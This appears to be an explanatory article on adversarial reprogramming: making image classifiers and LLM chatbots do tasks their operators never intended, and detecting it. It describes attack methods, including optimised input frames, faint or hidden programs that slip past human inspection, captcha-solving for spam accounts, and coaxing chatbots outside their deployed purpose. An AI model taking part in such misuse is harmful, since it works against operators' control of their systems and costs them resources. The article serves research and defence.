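# Making a deployed AI model do a task it was not meant for, and detecting it from the inputs

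## What counts as a task outside a model's training

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained machine-learning model perform a task of the attacker's choosing. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters only its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gave the first demonstrations, making image classifiers count squares and read digits. Out-of-scope use is a related but less technical practice that has come with products built on large language models. It means getting a deployed application to do work outside the purpose its operator had for it, whether or not the work is harmful. For example, a customer asks a shop's support chatbot for a computer program and gets one, and the shop pays for the computing.

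The image classifier is working outside its training, but the chatbot mostly isn't. This difference matters for detecting either case.

### Models, inputs and prompts

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. To train an image classifier, engineers repeatedly give it labelled photographs, measure the error in its answers, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The model's original task is whatever the engineers score it on during this process. In much of the research on reprogramming, that task is to pick one of 1,000 labels for a picture from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

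After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed. An operator, such as a company, deploys the model by putting it into service behind a website or app, where people send inputs and get outputs back. The deployed purpose is what the operator deployed the model to do, which can be far narrower than what the model can do.

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. Most of its training consists of predicting the next fragment of text across a large body of writing. Further training makes it follow instructions and decline some of them. In a commercial application, the operator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you help customers of this furniture shop with deliveries and returns", and the user's message comes after it. A law firm may rent the same model with the same parameters, so the system prompt is often most of the difference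 between the two products.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, while one with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Black-box attackers sometimes develop an attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that they own, and hope it will also work on the target.

The operator sees the inputs. A stateless detector judges each input on its own, while a stateful detector judges it together with stored earlier inputs or their fingerprints, which are short codes that largely match when the inputs are similar. Both kinds make mistakes. The share of legitimate inputs that a detector wrongly flags, called the false positive rate, often determines whether the detector is usable. At a million legitimate queries a day, a 1% rate means ten thousand false alarms daily.

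### The formal definition

Suppose a supermarket scale has a camera and a model, *f*, that names the fruit in a photograph of the tray. An attacker wants to use *f* for a different task, *g*, which is counting the coins in a small picture. Because *f* accepts only large photographs and returns only fruit names, the attacker has to convert the picture of coins into a large image and the fruit name into a number.

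The input mapping, *h_in*, takes a coin picture *x* and pastes it into the middle of a large card covered with a computed pattern. The output mapping, *h_out*, is a list on a scrap of paper on which "banana" means one coin, "lemon" means two, and so on. The attack succeeds if

h_out( f( h_in(x) ) ) = g(x)  for most x.

If someone shows the scale the card with the coins on it and looks up the resulting fruit on the list, the number is usually right. The pattern on the card is the adversarial program. It stays the same for every coin picture, and finding it is the hard part.

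Elsayed and colleagues wrote the condition as an equality. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses an "approximately equals" sign instead. This is closer to practice, because researchers report accuracy, which is the share of examples on which the two sides agree, and those examples must be fresh. The attacker needs practice pictures with known answers to find the pattern, but can afterwards submit pictures of coins that nobody has counted, and the model counts them. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, the attacker then only has to store the pattern, add it to each item and translate the label that comes back.

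If the definition allows any two mappings, then any model can do any task. For example, the attacker could count the coins inside *h_in* and show the scale a banana or a lemon depending on the count. The equation would hold, but the scale would have contributed nothing. The mappings must therefore take little computation compared with the task. The original experiments used a drawn border for the input and a fixed list of labels for the output, which Englert and Lazić describe as "simple and computationally inexpensive". How little computation is enough is a matter of judgement, but one sensible check is to ask how well the attacker would do using the two mappings without the model.

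Nothing in the equation mentions harm or permission. Englert and Lazić list uses of the same technique that its practitioners regard as plainly good, among them medical image classification and the prediction of whether a molecule is toxic. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey, go further and treat the scheme as a general way to adapt models. They define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to take on tasks outside its original training task through manipulation of its inputs and outputs, and they bring three families of methods under that heading:

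- model reprogramming, in which an optimiser computes a pattern to combine with the input, as with the card;
- prompt tuning, in which an optimiser computes extra numbers to insert among the model's internal representations of the input;
- prompt instruction, in which a person writes instructions or worked examples into the prompt.

Written examples fit the equation. The input mapping puts the examples before the new item, and the output mapping is either a rule that extracts the answer from the reply or the identity, which leaves the reply unchanged. Prompt tuning usually needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider who can only submit text to a service cannot use it directly.

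### Training, deployed purpose and terms

If the equation does not cover permission, some other criterion has to determine what counts as an attack. There are at least three, and writers on the subject often merge them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), for example, defines misuse as employing a system in ways that violate its "intended purpose, governing policies, or applicable laws". That definition may be adequate for a catalogue of threats, but it is too broad for working out what a detector should look for, because an input can violate one criterion and meet the others.

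The original task is a fact about the model's past: what the training process scored. It doesn't depend on who runs the model today.

The operator decides what a deployed model is for. In ordinary software, a program's purpose rarely differs from what it can do, because a translation program cannot print Python unless somebody wrote the code for it. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models reverse this, because the abilities come with the model and the developer's job shifts from building functions to restricting them. The paper formalises the result as an application's capability space, using a base model *M*, a set of constraints *C* that the developer adds, and a set *T* of tasks that the application is for. The probability that *M* under *C* completes a task should be above zero for tasks in *T* and go to zero for every task outside *T*.

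That specifies what the developer hopes for. A system prompt that asks a model to stick to translation makes a Python answer less likely, and an out-of-scope user is someone who finds an input for which that reduction is too small. Zhang and colleagues assume this user has ordinary privileges and cannot edit the constraints. They also found that 43.41% of 11,176 applications with public prompts stated no limits on capability. For those applications, only the developer knows the boundary of *T*.

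The terms of use between a provider and a customer set what the customer may do with a service, and they can forbid things that the model does well and the operator never thought about. Elsayed and colleagues warned that an attacker might use a provider's computing resources for work that breaks the provider's code of ethics, which they named as a further major danger besides the theft of those resources.

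Four cases show how far the lines diverge.

| Case | Original task | Deployed purpose | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier counts squares | Crossed | Crossed, if an operator runs it to label photographs | Depends on the service |
| A support chatbot writes Python | Not crossed | Crossed | Depends on the wording |
| A language model picks up a new labelling rule from a few examples in its prompt | Arguable | Not crossed in a general assistant | Not crossed, if the labelling is harmless |
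| A chatbot gives dangerous instructions | Ability not crossed; trained refusal crossed | Depends on the product | Crossed, where the terms forbid such content |

The square counter is a clear case because nobody had trained the classifiers to count, and their labels had no connection with numbers ("ostrich" stood for ten squares). The researchers ran the models themselves, so they broke no operator's rules. But they worried that an attacker could make the classifier behind an online photo service solve captchas (the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs) to open spam accounts in bulk. That use would be outside the classifier's training and deployed purpose, and would very probably violate the service's terms.

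The first of these does not apply to the support chatbot. A general-purpose language model has seen a lot of program code in training, and its makers want it to write Python well. The shop doesn't want its chatbot to do this, but that preference isn't encoded in the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who buys a translation application and gets it to print a line of Python. They call this "capability upgrade", although the model gains no new ability.

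The labelling rule is harder to classify. Suppose a prompt lists six product reviews, marks each one "blue" or "green" according to an unstated rule, and asks for the colour of a seventh. The rule may be new, in which case that specific task was not part of training. But text contains many lists whose pattern a reader has to continue, and the model was trained to continue text. Under Ye and colleagues' scheme this is reprogramming, though most users would call it ordinary use of the product.

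Whether giving dangerous instructions counts as a task outside a model's training depends on the stage of training. The model may well have learned the relevant knowledge from the text it was trained to predict, so the ability lies inside that stage. Later training taught the model to refuse. A user who gets the instructions has overcome that refusal rather than added a new task.

It is hard to define a language model's original task. If the task is to predict the next fragment of text, then answering a question about a sofa delivery and writing Python both fall outside it, and every useful prompt counts as reprogramming. If it includes everything the model learned while training to predict text, then hardly any request in ordinary language falls outside it. Ye and colleagues' broad usage makes sense for engineers choosing between ways to adapt a model, but it is of little use to an operator,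 because the shop's own system prompt would also count as reprogramming.

For general-purpose language models, the relevant boundary is the purpose the model was deployed for, so detecting misuse is a different problem than it is for an image classifier. An image with coins in the middle and static around the edge looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and a detector might flag it for that reason alone, though attackers can try to disguise it. But a polite request for a sorting function, sent to a shop's chatbot, looks like normal text. A detector has to know what the shop uses the chatbot for to recognize that the request is out of place.

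### How it differs from neighbouring attacks

Adversarial examples are the attacks most closely related to reprogramming and most often confused with it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, such as a slightly altered picture of a cat that the model labels "computer". The attacker may want any error or one particular wrong answer. Some of these attacks use one pattern for many inputs, as reprogramming does. Elsayed and colleagues mention a printed patch that pushes many classifiers towards a single answer, such as "toaster", whatever else is in view. An adversarial program is instead meant to make the model's answer vary with the input, so that each input gets the right answer for the new task. Englert and Lazić note that the maker of a universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to many images, wants natural images to be misclassified,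 whereas the reprogrammer wants high accuracy on the new task. The reprogrammer's pattern also need not be faint, since there is often no human viewer to fool.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards to an answer it would otherwise refuse. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) defines it similarly, as a way around built-in restrictions, safety mechanisms and ethical safeguards. By that definition, the Python request to the support chatbot is not a jailbreak, because the model has no safeguard against Python requests. Usage varies, however. Zhang and colleagues reserve "capability jailbreak" for an application that will carry out arbitrary tasks. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) applies the word to any clever prompt that makes a deployed model serve other purposes. Its example is a customer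 who told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and then got it to sell him a car for one dollar.

That last example fits its heading poorly, because talking to customers about cars was the chatbot's job. The customer got it to do that job badly, which Zhang and colleagues would call "capability downgrade", where crafted inputs spoil an application's performance on its intended task. This is closer to an adversarial example than to out-of-scope use. A request can also be both out of scope and forbidden. The 2026 paper on threat monitoring describes a user asking a corporate travel assistant for a phishing email, which is not part of booking travel and may well be something a safeguard prohibits.

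Model extraction aims to copy the model. The attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a new model on the pairs, so that it computes something close to *f*. A reprogrammer instead uses the deployed model to compute *g* at someone else's expense. An attacker with black-box access can combine the two attacks by first extracting a surrogate and then computing an adversarial program on it.

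Transfer learning, an everyday engineering method, also puts an old network to new use, but unlike reprogramming it can change the network's parameters. Shepherd draws the same distinction in a review of three early papers on reprogramming. The distinction is less clear when the original parameters stay fixed and a new layer is trained on top. Elsayed and colleagues count training a small new classifier on top of an existing network as transfer learning, while Ye and colleagues accept a trained layer on top of a frozen model's outputs as one form of output mapping. An outsider's options depend on what the service returns, because a trained output mapping has far more information if it receives scores for all 1,000 labels than if it receives only the winning label.

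In model hijacking by data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored examples to the training set, and the trained model then performs a hidden second task alongside its declared one. The result can resemble reprogramming from the outside, but here the model learned the second task in training and its parameters encode it. A reprogrammer works on a model that is already trained and doesn't need to influence its training.

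### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Elsayed and colleagues relate their attack to two older ideas in computer security. One is parasitic computing, which dates from 2001, when Albert-László Barabási and three colleagues got web servers on three continents to check candidate solutions to a logic problem without the owners' knowledge. They exploited the checksum, a sum that a receiving computer calculates to test whether a message arrived intact. Each message carried one candidate, and the sender set the checksum in advance so that the sum came out right only if the candidate solved the problem. The servers discarded messages with wrong candidates as damaged and replied to those with correct ones. In the notation above, packing a candidate into a message is *h_in*, the checksum test is *f*, and interpreting a reply as "solved" is *h_out*. The method was inefficient because handling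 each message took far more computation than the few additions it performed. *Implicit Simulations using Messaging Protocols*, a follow-up, identifies the extra rounds of messages as a drawback and proposes a version that uses simpler control messages.

The idea of a weird machine comes from the study of software exploits. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) describe how a crafted input can make fragments of a program's own code run in an order its programmers never planned. The fragments act as the instructions of a machine nobody meant to build, and the input acts as its program. They consider a working exploit a constructive proof that the target can carry out a computation its designers thought impossible. Elsayed and colleagues accept the comparison, except that their attacker can use the network but gains no access to the computer that hosts it. In *Avoiding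 a War on Unauthorized Computation*, Bratus and Shubina argue that writing an exploit differs technically from ordinary programming only in that the target's engineers did not anticipate the result. The chatbot that writes Python fits this description fairly well. It processes a request for code and a question about a delivery with the same parameters in the same way, and the two differ only in what the shop intended the chatbot to do.

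## How one fixed pattern gives an image classifier a new task

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six pre-trained image classifiers from TensorFlow-Slim, a public library of networks. Their method for computing an adversarial program requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's internal parameters. This requirement is easily met when anyone can download the network, so an operator who puts one of these networks behind a website unintentionally gives attackers that access.

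### The frame around the picture

The networks take colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, and the attacker's pictures are far smaller. A handwritten digit, at 28 by 28 pixels, covers less than 1% of that area. The attacker places the digit in the centre, and the adversarial program fills the frame around it.

Let *X* be the small picture, padded with zeros to full size. Let *W* be a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let *M* be a mask that is 0 where the small picture sits and 1 everywhere else. The program *P* and the finished input are

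P = tanh(W × M)

X_adv = X + P

where the multiplication runs entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The networks expect pixel values in that same range, so the frame is a valid image whatever numbers *W* contains. In the centre the mask makes *P* zero, and the small picture stays as it was. The mask isn't essential to the method: Elsayed and colleagues used it only to make the results easier to look at.

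The output mapping needs no computation. ImageNet's 1,000 labels have a fixed order, and the researchers assigned the first ten to the attacker's ten answers. In the counting task, "tench", a freshwater fish, means one square, and "great white shark" means three. The frame has to make the classifier give the label that matches the number of squares.

### Finding the pattern

For each of the attacker's practice pictures, the network gives a probability to every label. If the correct answer is *y*, and *L(y)* is the label that stands for it, the attacker looks for the *W* that makes

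−log p( L(y) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible on average over the practice pictures.

The left-hand term is the log-loss. It is close to zero when the network gives the wanted label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.001 gives 6.9. Because the 1,000 probabilities add up to 1, a good frame must also lower the probabilities of the 990 labels that the attacker's task doesn't use. The right-hand term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in *W*, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 or 0.05 in these experiments). It penalises large values to reduce overfitting, which is when a pattern works on the training images but fails on new ones.

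The attacker finds the frame by ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the frame's pixels change. The attacker calculates how a small change in each number of the frame would alter the loss, then adjusts the frame to reduce the loss. Elsayed and colleagues used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and made the adjustments smaller as training went on.

Training the pattern takes a lot of computation. For classifying digits with a network called Inception V3, training took 60,000 steps with 400 pictures each, or 24 million passes through the network, each followed by a backward pass to calculate the adjustments. The hardest of the three tasks took 90 million passes through the same network.

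But the attacker does this work only once. After that, the network does several billion multiplications for each new picture, and the attacker does almost nothing. The attacker also no longer needs the weights, because they can submit the finished inputs the same way other users submit photographs.

Whether the attack saves computing depends on how many pictures the attacker submits. At the 2018 settings, an attacker who wanted to classify digits would have to submit more than 24 million pictures before the stolen computing exceeded the computing used to train the frame. Less training can be enough, though. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post of July 2018, describes a replication on ResNet-18, a smaller network. Its frame reached 96.81% accuracy on digits after about 20 passes through the training set, or roughly 1.2 million pictures. Shepherd notes that the original researchers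 released no code but told their reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease", and the blogger's success within weeks supports that claim.

### Three tasks on six networks

Three of the networks belong to the Inception family of designs and three to the ResNet family. On their original task they get between 75.6% and 80.4% right. Elsayed and colleagues computed a separate frame for each combination of network and new task, and measured these accuracies:

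| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits (test images) | CIFAR-10 objects (test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

For the counting task, the researchers generated pictures with one to ten white squares on a grid of sixteen positions, and tested each frame on 100,000 of them. The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because all the squares are the same size and the picture's overall brightness therefore determines the count. There are also only 58,650 ways to arrange the squares, so the 100,000 test pictures contained many repeats and probably few arrangements that the optimiser hadn't already used. The task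 does show that a frame can link a quantity in the picture to ten unrelated labels.

Digits are a better test. MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digits with a separate set of test images. For all six networks, the frames' accuracy on the test images was within 0.6 percentage points of their accuracy on the practice images, and for three it was higher. This supports Elsayed and colleagues' conclusion that the frames hadn't just memorised the practice digits. Still, MNIST is easy. A small network trained directly on it gets above 99% and runs comfortably on a phone.

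CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Guessing would score 10%, so the networks' accuracy of 58.6% to 69.1% is a real effect, and the researchers compare it with what a simple, fully connected network can typically achieve. It is still a poor result for networks originally trained to recognise objects in photographs. Overfitting explains only a little of the shortfall, because accuracy on the practice images was also low, between 60% and 73%. The researchers could not tell whether their search had missed a much better frame or none existed.

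The arbitrary labels may have made the task harder. The first ten ImageNet labels are all fish and birds. If CIFAR-10's classes are assigned to them in their usual order, the correct label for a bird is "great white shark" and the correct label for a truck is "ostrich". The frame then has to override associations in the network that would have been useful. The 2018 replication tested a mapping based on those associations. It ran the CIFAR-10 training images through ResNet-18 without the frame, recorded which ImageNet labels the network gave each class, and assigned each of the 1,000 labels to the class that produced it most often. Accuracy rose from 61.84% with ten arbitrary labels to 67.63%, in fewer than half as many passes through the data. The same change raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, from 57.40% to 61.31%.

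A frame seems to work only on the network for which the attacker computed it. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the patterns for Inception networks looked different from those for ResNets. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* reports a direct test in which AlexNet was shown the digit frame for ResNet-18. AlexNet labelled almost every image "jigsaw puzzle", regardless of the digit, and two larger ResNets gave similar results. ResNet-18 itself also labelled a phone photograph of a framed digit "jigsaw puzzle". These trials were informal and the frames weren't optimised to transfer, so the results don't rule out a transferable frame. They do suggest that a frame computed on a surrogate model is likely to work poorly if the surrogate differs from the target.

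### Adversarial training did not help

In 2018 the best-known defence against adversarial examples was adversarial training, in which engineers add such examples, correctly labelled, to a network's training data. Elsayed and colleagues computed a digit frame for an Inception V3 trained this way. With the frame, the network classified 97.52% of test images correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3.

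They offer three likely reasons:

- Adversarial training teaches a network to avoid particular mistakes, whereas the reprogrammer wants to repurpose the network altogether.
- The examples in adversarial training differ from normal photographs by small amounts, while an adversarial program can be as strong as the pixel range allows.
- The defence may be specific to the original data. A network that resists tampering with photographs of animals and furniture need not resist anything when the picture is a handwritten digit.

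The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers one network and one task. The finished frame worked as well as before, but the researchers searched for 100,000 steps on the defended network instead of 60,000, so the defence may have somewhat increased the computation the attacker needed to prepare the frame. They didn't try training a network on reprogramming frames, which would have been a more relevant defence, though the operator would have had to guess what the frames and the attacker's tasks would look like.

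### Small, faint and hidden programs

A bright frame of coloured static around a tiny digit doesn't look like a photograph a customer would upload. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested how much of the frame the attacker could do without, using Inception V3 and MNIST digits in all trials.

In the first experiment, test accuracy fell as the frame shrank. It was 96% with the program on 55% of the pixels, 95% on 24%, and 83% on 5%. An attacker can thus give up three quarters of the image area and lose about two and a half points of accuracy, but shrinking the program to 5% loses about 12 more.

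They then kept the frame large and made it faint, by limiting how far any pixel could move to 10%, 6% or 3% of the pixel range. At the lowest limits the pattern is nearly imperceptible. Finally they hid the digit as well, as follows:

1. They rearranged the pixels of the digit in a fixed scrambled order, the same for every digit, so that no recognisable shape was left.
2. They combined the scrambled digit with the program and scaled the sum down by a small factor α.
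3. They added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph and cut off any values outside the valid range.

As a formula, with "shuffle" for the fixed rearrangement,

X_adv = clip( photo + α · tanh( shuffle(X) + W × shuffle(M) ) )

and the optimiser looks for *W* with the same loss as before. To a person the result looks like the original photograph, but the label that comes back still encodes the digit. Scrambling on its own does little damage, since these networks can classify scrambled digits almost as accurately as intact ones. Squeezing everything into a few per cent of the pixel range does more. Across the faint and the hidden versions, test accuracy ranged from 96% down to 77%.

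A program with 77% accuracy misreads almost one digit in four. That is too many errors for some purposes, but an attacker who solves captchas to open spam accounts can try again after a failure. An operator would not catch the hidden version by looking at single images, and the researchers expected that better hiding schemes and a better choice of photograph would make it even harder to detect. However, they used the same photograph for every digit, so anyone who compared the inputs with one another would have found a long series of near-identical pictures.

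### Why the network must be nonlinear

The frame is identical for every picture, so it cannot carry any information about the digit. All it can do is change how the network responds to the pixels in the middle. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this is impossible in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write the model's input as the picture *x* followed by the program *t*, with separate weights *v* and *u* for the two parts. The output is

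v·x + u·t

The program affects only the second term, by adding a constant to it. The constant can make the model favour one answer over another for every picture, but it does not change the weights applied to the picture.

Neural networks escape this limit because they contain nonlinear steps. The commonest is the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough for a very small reprogrammable network. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, let *t* be the program, and let

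f = ReLU(x1 + t − 1) + ReLU(x2 − t)

If t = 1, the left-hand part is ReLU(x1), which equals x1. The right-hand part is ReLU(x2 − 1), which is 0 because x2 is never more than 1. If t = 0, the left-hand part is ReLU(x1 − 1), which is always 0, and the right-hand part is x2. The complete behaviour is:

| x1 | x2 | f when t = 1 | f when t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
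| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With t = 1 the network returns x1 regardless of x2, and with t = 0 it returns x2 regardless of x1. The formula stays the same, and the program determines which input the output depends on by making the value entering one of the ReLUs so negative that the corresponding input no longer has any effect.

No linear score can use t to switch between returning x1 and returning x2. Suppose a model calculates a·x1 + b·x2 + c·t + d and answers 1 when the total is above zero. To return x1 when t = 1, it must score the input (1, 0) above zero and the input (0, 1) at or below zero, which requires a to be greater than b. To return x2 when t = 0, it must score (0, 1) above zero and (1, 0) at or below zero, which requires b to be greater than a, so no choice of weights can do both.

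A program can still change a linear model's task by moving its threshold. For example, a model might output 1 when x1 + x2 − t − 0.5 is above zero, where the program sets t. With t = 0, a single 1 among the inputs is enough, so the model computes OR. With t = 1, both inputs have to be 1, so it computes AND. However, the program cannot change the order in which the model ranks its inputs. The claim by Elsayed and colleagues that reprogramming must exploit nonlinear behaviour is therefore slightly too strong for the simplest cases, but correct for any new task that needs a different ranking.

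In a real image network, the frame's contribution to the first layer is the same for every picture, so it acts as a change to that layer's biases, the constants added before each nonlinear step. The first layer of a convolutional network (the kind used here) processes small patches of the image, and most patches contain only frame or only digit. Later layers combine increasingly wide areas, and there the frame can turn off some of the units that process the digit and turn on others.

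Englert and Lazić later built such a program by hand for a two-layer ReLU network and a task with two classes. They sort the units into helpful ones, which push the output towards the right answer, and unhelpful ones. Their program adds nothing to the helpful units and a large negative number to the unhelpful ones, which reduces their contribution. The small example above works the same way on a smaller scale. Nonlinearity doesn't guarantee success, though. The same six architectures with random, untrained weights are just as nonlinear, and most of them did badly on digits.

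### What later work kept and changed

Researchers still use the basic 2018 arrangement, though most now use it for their own purposes rather than as an attack. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Earlier methods for CLIP computed a single pattern for all the descriptions, but the 2025 method computes several.

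Enlarging the input picture has also worked better than the plain frame. In the July 2018 replication, stretching the digit to the full size of the program instead of leaving it in a small window raised accuracy on ResNet-18 from 96.81% to 97.87%. Englert and Lazić found that a blend of the enlarged picture and the program also outperformed the frame on networks with random weights. Text requires a different input mapping because a number can't be added to a word. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) replaces the addition with a learned transformation of discrete symbols.

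The largest change is to the output mapping, and it helps explain the weak CIFAR-10 results. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, suspected that the classifier's outputs already contained much of the information the new task needed and that a one-to-one list of labels discarded it. Their method leaves the frame at its starting value, without any search. It runs each practice image through the frozen network once, records all 1,000 scores, and calculates the average scores for each new class and how the scores vary together. From these it derives a formula that turns the 1,000 scores of any new image into an answer.

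On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this method reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for randomly assigned labels and a frame trained for 200 passes through the data. Over twelve image collections, the averages were 68.6% and 27.2%, respectively. The low CIFAR-10 figures of 2018 were therefore probably due more to the crude list of labels than to a lack of usable information in the networks' responses.

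The two methods are not fully comparable. The 2018 attacker needed only the top-scoring label, whereas this method needs all 1,000 scores. For ten classes, its output mapping also contains about 10,000 numbers calculated from labelled examples, which makes it similar to transfer learning.

The better mapping does not always make the input pattern unnecessary. On photographs of house numbers, Li and colleagues got 72.3% from ResNet-18 without training a pattern, slightly less than the 73.5% for random labels with a trained pattern. Training a pattern for twenty passes raised their result to 77.0%, but an older method that trains the pattern and a linear output mapping together reached 82.1%. The gap was wider with a larger network, at 56.5% without pattern training against 85.7% for the older method. They explain that a mapping can only recover distinctions that remain in the network's scores.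 A classifier trained on objects may separate cats from trucks in its scores whatever surrounds them, but it is less likely to separate a 3 from an 8, and the input pattern still makes a large difference for digits.

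## Why reprogramming works, and when it fails

One explanation for these results is that a network trained on photographs has learned to detect edges, strokes and textures, and the adversarial program reuses those detectors to classify digits. Engineers rely on this kind of reuse in transfer learning. If this were the whole explanation, the attack should fail on inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

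### Scrambled digits

Elsayed and colleagues tested this by shuffling the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same random order, which leaves a speckled square with no strokes. They computed new frames for the same six ImageNet networks, which then classified 96.8% to 97.2% of the scrambled test digits correctly. Four of the six networks did better on scrambled digits than on intact ones.

The attacker's pictures therefore don't have to resemble the original data. But this counts against only a simple version of the reuse explanation. A fixed rearrangement of the pixels removes the shapes but keeps the information, because a pixel that is usually bright in a 7 is still usually bright in its new position. Even a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, gets about 92% of MNIST digits right, whether or not the pixels are scrambled. The trained weights could still help by supplying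 a large variety of well-scaled responses to the pixels, from which the frame selects useful ones. Testing that idea requires untrained networks.

### Networks without training

Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on the same six architectures with random weights. Four reached only 10.3% to 18.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, and Inception V3 reached 45.4%. But ResNet V2 50 reached 93.3%, less than two points below its trained version. The researchers concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming.

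The exception limits that conclusion. One working frame proves that an attacker can reprogram an untrained network, while a failed search shows only that the optimiser didn't find a frame. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether their failed searches had missed a good frame or there was none to find. They suggested that the random weights may have been badly scaled. The search on ResNet V2 50 also used 12 million pictures, against 4.8 million for each of the two larger ResNets. That can't be the whole reason for the difference, because the searches on Inception V3 and V4 used 20 million each and still reached far lower accuracy.

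Englert and Lazić followed up on the suggestion about scaling. All the networks they used contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network, these averages are set to default values, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić sent 50 images of random noise through each network to set the averages, without changing the random weights. They then blended each digit, at 4.6% strength, into a full-size pattern.

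Five of Englert and Lazić's six untrained networks classified between 88.8% and 91.8% of the test digits correctly, and the sixth, ResNet-152V2, classified 72.0% correctly. These are averages over five random draws of the weights. The trained networks of 2018 scored 95.0% to 97.5%, so training on photographs helps with MNIST but isn't necessary. The finding may not extend to harder tasks. Accuracy was lower in several cases on two more difficult collections, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters, and Englert and Lazić did not test photographs of objects.

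### Gradients that agree

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) looked for a quantity that distinguishes successful reprogramming from failed attempts. They had failed to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to recognize Arabic ones, which should have been easy.

Their explanation starts from the gradient. For item *i*, the gradient g_i lists how fast that item's loss rises as each value in the frame rises. Let G be the average of these gradients over all items. If the attacker changes the frame by δ, the average loss is approximately

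L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·G

Each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. To make δ·G as low as possible, the attacker picks −1 wherever G is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. Every entry then contributes −|G_j|, and with *d* adjustable values in the frame the loss falls by

|G_1| + |G_2| + … + |G_d|

This sum, written ‖G‖₁, measures the size of the average gradient. It tends to grow with the number of values the attacker controls. It also depends on agreement between the items. If brightening a pixel lowers the loss for one digit and raises it equally for another, the two effects cancel and the pixel is useless to the attacker. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by

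r = ‖G‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁ over the items)

which is 0 if everything cancels and 1 if no two items pull any pixel in opposite directions. They also claim that gradients at right angles to each other are enough for r = 1, and they expect alignment to increase with dimension partly for that reason. This is wrong in general: (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and give r = 0.5. For *n* independent random gradients with normally distributed entries, r is about 1/√n, however many pixels there are.

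The calculation is also only a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes or a loss with little curvature. An adversarial program can use the full range of pixel values, so its changes may be large.

Zheng and colleagues ran fourteen combinations of network, training data and new task. For networks trained on ImageNet they considered only the scores of the first ten labels, which makes the attack somewhat easier than in 2018. These are their results for AlexNet:

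| AlexNet trained on | New task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Nothing (random weights) | MNIST | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Nothing (random weights) | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

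Across all fourteen combinations, accuracy correlated strongly with the alignment at the end of the search (0.98). It did not correlate significantly with the alignment at the start, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits started with an alignment of about 92% but were among the failures. This is probably because, before the search, a network tends to put nearly all the unfamiliar digits into one or two classes. The items are then strongly aligned in moving away from those classes, which lowers the loss but doesn't help to tell the digits apart.

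This is a serious weakness if the aim is prediction. The attacker can calculate the final alignment only after finding the program, and by then can measure the accuracy directly. Englert and Lazić call the correlation unsurprising for that reason and see no clear way to predict success from it. Their experiments also make the failures of untrained networks harder to interpret, because low alignment in such a network may be mostly a symptom of bad scaling. Zheng and colleagues got 11.8% on MNIST from an untrained EfficientNet, while Englert and Lazić got 91.8% from an untrained EfficientNet-B0 after filling in the batch normalisation records.

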